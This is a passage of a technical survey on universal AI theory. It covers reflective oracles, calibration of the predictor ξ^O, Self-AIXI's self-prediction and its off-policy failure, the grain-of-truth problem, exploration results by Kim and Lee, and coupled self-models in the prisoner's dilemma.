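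For random rules, Kusum assumes that a program can determine at which positions the rule applies and compute the probabilities it gives there. If the true probabilities of the bits at these positions, given the whole history, always match the rule's, then ξ^O's forecasts for these bits converge to them with probability 1. The other bits may come from any source. In the forum post's case, where a fair coin alternates with an adversary's non-computable choices, the forecasts for the coin converge to 1/2. A hypothesis with slightly wrong percept forecasts can no longer compensate with better action forecasts, because the revised predictor uses the same action forecasts as ξ^O.

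### Intervals, calibration and longer horizons

A model may also give a range of probabilities instead of an exact value, such as a chance of rain tomorrow between 0.3 and 0.5, given the weather so far. Vanessa Kosoy formalised such incomplete models in 2017 as convex sets of probability laws, and constructed a forecaster that learns any countable family of them under certain conditions. Kusum proves a similar result for ξ^O itself when a program can compute the lower and upper limits after every history.

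The revised predictor moves each forecast to the nearest value in the permitted interval. A forecast of 0.8 becomes 0.5, a forecast of 0.1 becomes 0.3, and a forecast of 0.4 stays the same. If the true probability is anywhere in the interval, this never increases the expected loss. If the forecast is 0.8 and the true probability is 0.4, for instance, the revision reduces the expected loss by

0.4 · ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.6 · ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.36.

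In general, the expected saving is at least twice the squared distance between the forecast and the interval. The total expected saving is at most (k + C) · ln 2, so the expected squared distances add up to at most (k + C) · ln 2 / 2, and the distance tends to zero with probability 1. Ignoring the constant C, limits with a 100-bit description give a sum of at most about 35, so a forecast lies more than 0.1 outside the interval on at most about 3,500 steps on average. The results on selected bits are special cases in which the interval has zero width at the selected positions and runs from 0 to 1 elsewhere.

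A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the events it gives a probability of 0.6 happen. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a Bayesian predictor assigns probability 1 to its own calibration. Kusum proves that ξ^O is calibrated in a weighted sense on every sequence, with no assumption about the source. The weighting covers the steps where the forecast for a 1 lies in some range, say between 0.6 and 0.7, and gives less weight to forecasts near the ends of the range. If the total weight is infinite, the weighted frequency of ones gets and stays arbitrarily close to the range. The weights must change gradually because no program can always determine whether a forecast is exactly 0.6.

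If ξ^O were not calibrated, a revised predictor could improve on its total log-loss without limit. Suppose ξ^O keeps forecasting 0.6 while 70% of the bits are ones. A revised predictor that raises these forecasts to 0.696 gains about 0.022 nats per step on average. If describing the revision takes 100 bits, the total gain cannot exceed about 69 nats plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, the mismatch could last only about 3,200 steps.

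Calibration alone is a weak property. A forecaster that always assigns probability 1/2 is calibrated on the sequence 0 1 0 1 ... but never learns the pattern. ξ^O learns it because the sequence is computable.

The interval theorem also extends to events in the next m bits, for any fixed m. A model might specify, after every history, that the next ten bits contain at least one 1 with probability of at least 0.9. Kusum divides the sequence into blocks of m bits and revises ξ^O's forecast for each block as a whole. There are m possible places for the first block to start, and adding up the bounds for all of them covers every step. The expected squared distances then add up to at most

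(m/2) · (k + log₂ m + C) · ln 2,

with log₂ m rounded up and k now the number of bits needed to describe m, the events and the limits. For k = 100 and m = 10, this is about 360 if we ignore the constant. The theorem covers only a fixed number of steps ahead, so for random rules it gives no guarantee about the whole infinite future.

Kusum also shows that dominance does not guarantee that every hypothesis in the class can in turn be computed from the predictor's forecasts. For any predictor that gives every string positive probability, Kusum constructs a measure that stays within a factor of two of it on every string but contains a sequence that no program could compute from the forecasts.

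However, one can choose a dominating predictor that contains all the necessary information. Kusum sets aside the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, and uses each to record one forecast of one hypothesis. To record a probability of 0.8, the new predictor forecasts 1/3 + 0.8/3, or 0.6, after that history. Any sequence starts with at most one of these histories, so the new predictor gives every string at least a third of the probability ξ^O gave it, and therefore still dominates the class. It is unknown whether the original ξ^O also contains the necessary information.

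### Many oracles, random answers and sources outside the class

There are many reflective oracles, and the choice between them affects the predictions. A program that queries the oracle about itself and outputs the answer always outputs 1 under some oracles and always outputs 0 under others. If a program never halts, an oracle may complete it in any way. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that every probability measure belongs to the reflective class of some oracle. No single class contains them all, because each class has only as many members as there are programs. The computable measures belong to every class, and Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any others do.

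On data from a computable source, the predictors for all reflective oracles therefore converge to the same probabilities. If the source itself uses a reflective oracle, the guarantee holds only if the predictor uses the same one. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical when several agents predict one another, and find it hard to justify. They consider it sensible for an agent that models itself and its environment, since the convergence results hold for any true environment in the class, even one that doesn't use the oracle.

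The oracle's random answers can also make the agents that use it behave randomly. When two actions are equally good, the oracle determines the probability that the agent takes each one. A predictor that shares the oracle can learn these probabilities but cannot predict the individual choices, just as it cannot predict a fair coin. A fixed rule such as "prefer left" doesn't always remove the randomness, because the agent can't always tell when two actions are tied. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein note that deterministic optimal policies always exist but typically can't be computed with the oracle.

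Some sources remain outside the class. If the contrary agent acts against ξ^O instead of M_norm, and still takes action 0 whenever the forecast is exactly 1/2, ξ^O never learns the agent's action sequence. If the oracle is limit computable, the class also excludes a sequence that lists the answers to all halting questions. It excludes some limit-computable measures too, because ξ^O is then limit computable and, by Hutter's result, no limit-computable predictor covers all such measures. Kusum's theorems still apply to the selected bits of sequences like these, because they hold whatever the source of the other bits.

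Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor acknowledge that reflective oracles don't exist in the real world. With the oracle, a predictor can obtain the exact probabilities another predictor assigns, however long they would take to calculate. A real predictor has limited time, so it would also have to be uncertain about mathematical facts, such as the result of a calculation another predictor is still running.

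## Agents that predict their own actions

The reflective predictor forecasts an agent's actions as well as its percepts. AIXI and joint AIXI don't use forecasts of their own actions, because when they evaluate an action they assume they will follow their plan afterwards. An agent can instead predict what it will do later and use that prediction to decide what to do now. It then needs to plan only one step ahead, but its self-predictions can become accurate even if its choices remain poor.

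### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own actions. AIXI repeats an exhaustive search at every step. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero save some of this work by training a network to predict the moves their search will find. Self-AIXI searches only over its next action.

Self-AIXI keeps two separate mixtures. The environment mixture, which we shorten to ξ, predicts percepts and takes actions as inputs. The policy mixture ζ is a weighted mixture of the policies in some class P, and it predicts the agent's own actions. After each action a, the weight of a policy π is multiplied by π(a | h)/ζ(a | h), so policies that predicted the agent's behaviour well gain weight. The value of taking action a after history h is

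Q(h, a) = (1 − γ) · E[r_t + γ · r_(t+1) + γ² · r_(t+2) + ...],

where r_t is the reward in cycle t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The expectation assumes that the agent takes a now, that ξ generates all percepts and that ζ generates all later actions. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest value. AIXI's formula has the best later actions in place of the predicted ones.

A small game shows how self-prediction can replace planning. Each round has two cycles. In the first, the agent presses A or B. After A, the agent gets a reward of 0.4 in the second cycle whatever it does. After B, it can press C for a reward of 1 or D for no reward. Suppose the agent knows these rules and counts only the rewards of the current round.

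If the agent has no idea what it would do after B, it predicts C with probability 1/2. B is then worth 0.5 and A is worth 0.4, so it presses B. In the second cycle it presses C, which is worth 1 rather than 0. If it learns about itself by Laplace's rule, the probability it assigns to pressing C after B rises to 2/3, then 3/4, and so on towards 1. The agent now predicts that it will press B and then C, although it never planned to.

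Catt and colleagues also write Q as an average over all pairs of policies and environments, using their current posterior weights. Wyeth and colleagues point out that this version is wrong because it doesn't update on the action being considered. Suppose an agent gets a reward for pressing the same button twice, and its two equally likely self-hypotheses are "I always press L" and "I always press R". If it presses L, the first hypothesis must be true, so it should expect to press L again and get the reward. With unchanged weights, the probability of the reward is only 1/2.

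In their main theorem, Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference between AIXI's value and Self-AIXI's value tends to zero if the true environment is one of the hypotheses in ξ, Self-AIXI's own policy belongs to P, and one further condition holds. Both values are calculated under ξ, on the histories that Self-AIXI produces.

The proof first shows that ζ's predictions merge with the agent's behaviour, because ζ dominates every policy in P. The agent's action is always at least as good as the behaviour ζ predicts, so once predictions and behaviour agree, no change to a single action can improve the predicted behaviour by much. A policy is optimal if no single change can improve it after any history. This last step requires all histories, but merging covers only those the agent tends to produce.

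The further condition, which Catt and colleagues call being sensible off-policy, fills this gap. The agent's expected shortfall from the optimum after the worst next action must be at most 1 + α times its shortfall after the action it actually takes, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ. With γ = 0.9, the first shortfall must be less than about 11% larger than the second. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except for some exotic classes.

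They also tested computable approximations of the two agents. The Self-AIXI approximation did better than the AIXI approximation in three environments and equally well in two.

### The grain-of-truth problem

Catt and colleagues assume that P contains Self-AIXI's policy but do not construct such a class. If the agent breaks ties by a fixed rule, its policy is not in the obvious candidate, the class of all lower semicomputable policies.

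Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI is not computable also works for Self-AIXI. If Self-AIXI were computable, P would contain its policy. ξ and ζ would then together learn to predict the whole history in the environment that rewards the agent only for departing from that policy, which leads to the same contradiction. Self-AIXI's policy is therefore not computable, and because it is deterministic, it is not lower semicomputable either.

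Adding Self-AIXI's missing policy to P does not obviously help, because it changes ζ. This changes the values of actions and may change what the agent does, so the added policy may no longer be the agent's policy. Adding ξ to its own class of environments does not cause this problem, because a mixture of ξ with itself is still ξ.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised the same difficulty in 1993 for players in repeated games. A Bayesian player learns to predict its opponents if its prior gives positive probability to their actual strategies. If the opponents are also Bayesian, their best strategies depend on their own beliefs about everyone else. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. A single Nash equilibrium gives a trivial solution, in which each player already knows what the others will do.

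Wyeth and colleagues define the property for a class of policies and a class of games. From one player's point of view, the game and the other players together form an environment. The player's prior must give positive probability to every event that has positive probability in this environment, and the class of policies must contain one that is optimal under the prior. In a stronger version, the environment must be one of the player's hypotheses.

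John Nachbar proved that in many repeated games no class of strategies can meet four conditions at once:

- the players learn to predict one another;
- the class stays the same under simple changes, such as renaming actions;
- each player always has a nearly best response in the class;
- for every random policy in the class, some deterministic policy in the class takes only actions to which the random one gives more than some fixed probability.

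The policies that programs can carry out with a reflective oracle meet the first three conditions but not the last. For example, Wyeth and colleagues describe a policy that, at each step t, queries the oracle for what program number t would do and then does the opposite. If program t is deterministic, the policy gives probability zero to the action that program takes at step t, so no deterministic program can follow the policy at every step.

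For Self-AIXI, they let P be the class of all such policies and let ξ cover all environments that programs can simulate with the same oracle. The oracle completes actions and percepts separately, so an incomplete action distribution becomes a distribution over actions only. Each class has a member that dominates the others, and these members serve as ζ and ξ. A program with the oracle can carry out Self-AIXI by comparing the values of actions, as for the optimal policies in the previous section, so Self-AIXI's policy is in P. Nothing has to be added to ζ, because it already covers all programs that use the oracle, including those that consult ζ.

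The agent's predictions of its own actions therefore converge to its true action probabilities. This does not prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, because Wyeth and colleagues leave aside the off-policy condition, which they note nobody has shown to hold for any pair of classes.

### Predicting a universe that contains the agent

Meulemans and colleagues replace the two mixtures with a single mixture over universes, where a universe is a program that prints the whole history. The class of universes must include some that contain agents predicting with the mixture over that same class. Their framework, Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence, meets this requirement with a new kind of oracle.

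Let ρ be a weighted mixture of all universes that may use the oracle. A query consists of a history h, a bit b and a threshold p. The oracle must answer yes if ρ's probability for b after h is greater than p, and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. The definition is circular because the oracle describes ρ, which is a mixture of programs that use the oracle. A mixture that satisfies the definition is a reflective universal inductor.

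To prove that one exists, Meulemans and colleagues restrict the programs. Before printing each bit, a program must calculate, without using the oracle, the largest number of queries it will make for that bit. They then prove two theorems:

- **Existence.** For every lower semicomputable universal prior over these restricted programs, there is an oracle that satisfies the definition, together with its mixture ρ. There may be more than one.
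- **Convergence.** For every universe λ in the class, ρ merges with λ with probability 1 under λ.

The second theorem follows from dominance by the standard argument. Because λ covers actions as well as percepts, the theorem also implies that an agent inside λ learns to predict its own behaviour, provided λ is in the class.

To choose an action, an agent plans its next k actions and lets ρ predict the ones after that. The exact values can require infinitely many queries, so the agent estimates them to within ε. Both k and ε may change over time at any computable rate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a restricted program can implement such an agent. If any number of these agents interact in an environment that a restricted program can also simulate, the resulting universe is in the class. This solves the grain-of-truth problem for agents that predict themselves and the world together.

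They also build a version with reflective oracles. The two differ as follows.

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a query is about | any program's output | the forecasts of one mixture |
| Probability lost when a program never halts | goes to 0 or 1 as the oracle chooses | stays missing |
| Priors of agents that share the oracle | may differ | must be the same |
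| Planning | unlimited horizon | a finite number of steps, with a small error |

Meulemans and colleagues assume that the agent in these universes has a fixed program, which neither the agent nor the environment can rewrite. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had proposed a measure of intelligence for a more fully embedded agent. The environment computes that agent, can modify it, and limits its time and memory.

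### Accurate self-prediction and poor choices

In the game with buttons A and B, the agent did well because it began by assigning equal probabilities to the actions it might take after B. Now suppose it considers three hypotheses about itself.

| Hypothesis about the agent | Weight at the start | Probability of pressing B | What it does after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses A | 0.5 | 0 | presses C |
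| Rarely presses B, then chooses well | 0.1 | 0.01 | presses C |
| Rarely presses B, then chooses badly | 0.4 | 0.01 | presses D |

To evaluate B, the agent updates on pressing B, which rules out the first hypothesis. The other two have weights in the ratio 1 to 4, so the agent predicts that it would press C with probability 0.2. B is therefore worth 0.2, while A is worth 0.4, so the agent presses A.

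Pressing A favours the first hypothesis but leaves the ratio between the other two at 1 to 4, so B is still worth 0.2 in every later round. Meanwhile, the agent's self-predictions keep improving. The probability it assigns to pressing B falls from 0.005 to below one in a million after 1,000 rounds. Its reward forecasts are also right, since A always gives 0.4.

The first hypothesis is true. The agent always presses A, and if it reached the second cycle after pressing B, it would press C, because C gives more reward. Its class of policies contains the true one, and its weight on that policy tends to 1. But it gets a reward of 0.4 per round when it could get 1, because the true hypothesis gives B probability zero, so it doesn't affect the forecast of what would follow B.

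Here the agent knows exactly how the environment works, unlike the agent in the background section, which had a wrong belief about what a button does. AIXI with the same knowledge would plan to press B and then C. Self-AIXI fails because it has a wrong belief about its own behaviour in a situation it never enters. The off-policy condition also fails, because the predicted behaviour falls 0.8 short of the best after B, whereas no more reward can be lost in the round after A.

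An agent that plans two steps would avoid this trap. To trap an agent that plans k steps, we can put k − 1 empty cycles between B and the choice of C or D. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such failures can occur under a Solomonoff prior. For every fixed k, some computable environment and choice of universal machine prevent the agent from converging to the best response under its own beliefs, even though the true universe is among its hypotheses. Their theorem covers Self-AIXI, where k = 1, and disproves the conjecture that the off-policy condition holds for all reasonable classes.

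If k grows without limit and ε shrinks to zero, the agent's choices become nearly optimal under its own beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues show that when several such agents interact, they approach a "subjective equilibrium", in which each agent responds almost optimally to its beliefs, and its beliefs about what will actually happen are almost correct. Its beliefs about what would follow other actions may still be wrong, because it has no observations to check them against.

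### What exploration adds

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) repair Self-AIXI by making it explore. With probability τ the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest value. Each of the n possible actions therefore always has a probability of at least τ/n.

In the game, let τ be 0.1. The agent now presses B in at least 5% of rounds and then presses C 95% of the time. It soon learns this about itself, so B's value rises to about 0.95 and the agent switches to pressing B. It then earns

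0.95 · 0.95 + 0.05 · 0.4 ≈ 0.92

per round. It falls short of 1 only because it keeps exploring.

Kim and Lee prove this in general. If an exploring agent's hypotheses include both the true environment and its own policy, then with probability 1 its shortfall from the best possible value in that environment eventually stays below some ε that depends on τ. They do not need the off-policy condition, because exploration also makes forecasts after unusual actions accurate. With two actions and τ = 0.1, every sequence of three actions has a probability of at least 0.05³, or one in 8,000. The error in the forecasts after such a sequence is therefore at most a fixed multiple of 8,000 times the error in the agent's overall forecast. Since the overall error tends to zero, the error after such a sequence does too.

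The rest of the proof follows the best policy for L steps. The agent's total shortfall is at most the sum of what it could gain by changing one action at each of these steps, plus γ^L for all later steps. Each of these gains is small once the agent's value estimates are accurate.

Kim and Lee use the same proof for AIQI, an agent that has no model of the environment and predicts its future reward directly from the history and the next action. Because that reward depends on what the agent does later, AIQI still has to predict itself implicitly, and it needs its own version of the grain of truth. Reflective oracles again provide one if the agent may break ties at random.

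Thompson sampling is another way to explore. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. It plans fully instead of predicting its own actions, so it would press B and C in the game from the start. The random draws help the agent correct wrong beliefs about the environment.

Suppose the left button always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent assigns probability 0.9 to the hypothesis that pressing the right button ends all reward forever, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that it brings a reward of 1 forever. AIXI values the right button at 0.1 and never presses it. An agent that uses Thompson sampling draws the favourable hypothesis one time in ten, so it presses the right button after ten draws on average.

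The agent doubles its reward if the favourable hypothesis is true and loses everything otherwise. Even after losing everything, it is still optimal in the sense used in the theorems about exploration, because they compare the agent with the best policy from its current history onward, and no policy can recover the loss. Catt and colleagues reject this kind of optimality as their standard, citing a result that agents which achieve it in sufficiently general environments are certain to destroy themselves eventually.

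Wyeth and colleagues show that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out Thompson sampling if the prior weights add up to one and the program can compute them with the oracle. If all players in a computable game use Thompson sampling, the probability that each player is within ε of a best response tends to 1. The players do not need to know the game, or even that there are other players. With a suitable oracle, their strategies are limit computable.

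### Separate and coupled self-models

Self-AIXI's two mixtures have independent priors, so the agent's own actions provide no evidence about its environment. They can provide such evidence in Meulemans and colleagues' mixture, as they can under action-conditioned M.

Meulemans and colleagues measure the coupling in a universe λ with policy π and environment ν by

log [w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν))],

where w(π) is the total prior weight of universes with that policy and w(ν) is the total for that environment. The measure is zero if the weight of λ is what an independent prior would give it. It is large if a joint description is much shorter than two separate ones, as with a copy of the agent. They prove that a Solomonoff prior is always coupled, whatever the universal machine and the encoding of programs, and that it contains universes in which this measure is as large as we like.

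Coupling can change what an agent does when it meets another that runs similar code. Take the prisoner's dilemma from the section on evidence, in which mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Suppose the agent gives probability q to universes in which the other player is a copy whose move always matches its own. In the remaining universes, the other player cooperates with probability p regardless. If both kinds of universe give the agent's own move the same probability, then

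value of cooperating = q · 2 + (1 − q) · 2p

value of defecting = q · 1 + (1 − q) · (1 + 2p).

The difference is 2q − 1, so the agent cooperates if it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy. Self-AIXI could make the same forecasts only with an environment in which its move causes the other player's move, like the echo environment. If Self-AIXI treats the other player's move as independent of its own, it and its copy both defect, and each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get by both cooperating.

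A coupled self-model can also keep an agent in a poor choice. Suppose the other player is a simple program that always cooperates, but the agent gives this hypothesis a probability of 0.4 and gives 0.6 to the hypothesis that the other player is a copy of itself. Cooperating is worth 2 under both hypotheses. Defecting is worth 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 3 = 1.8, so the agent cooperates. The other player cooperates too, which both hypotheses predicted with the same probability, so their weights do not change. The agent keeps cooperating and predicts every move correctly, but it never learns that defecting would yield 3.

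Exploration would correct this mistake, but it can also end cooperation between real copies. Suppose two copies usually cooperate, but each defects 5% of the time based on its own coin tosses. When one defects by chance, the other usually still cooperates. Both learn that defecting yields an average reward of 0.95 · 3 + 0.05 · 1 = 2.9, while cooperating yields 1.9. If they count only the current round, both switch to defecting and then get about 1 each. This agrees with Kim and Lee's theorem that AIQI agents playing one another converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. If the copies also shared their coin tosses, their moves would still match, and each would learn that defecting yields only 1.
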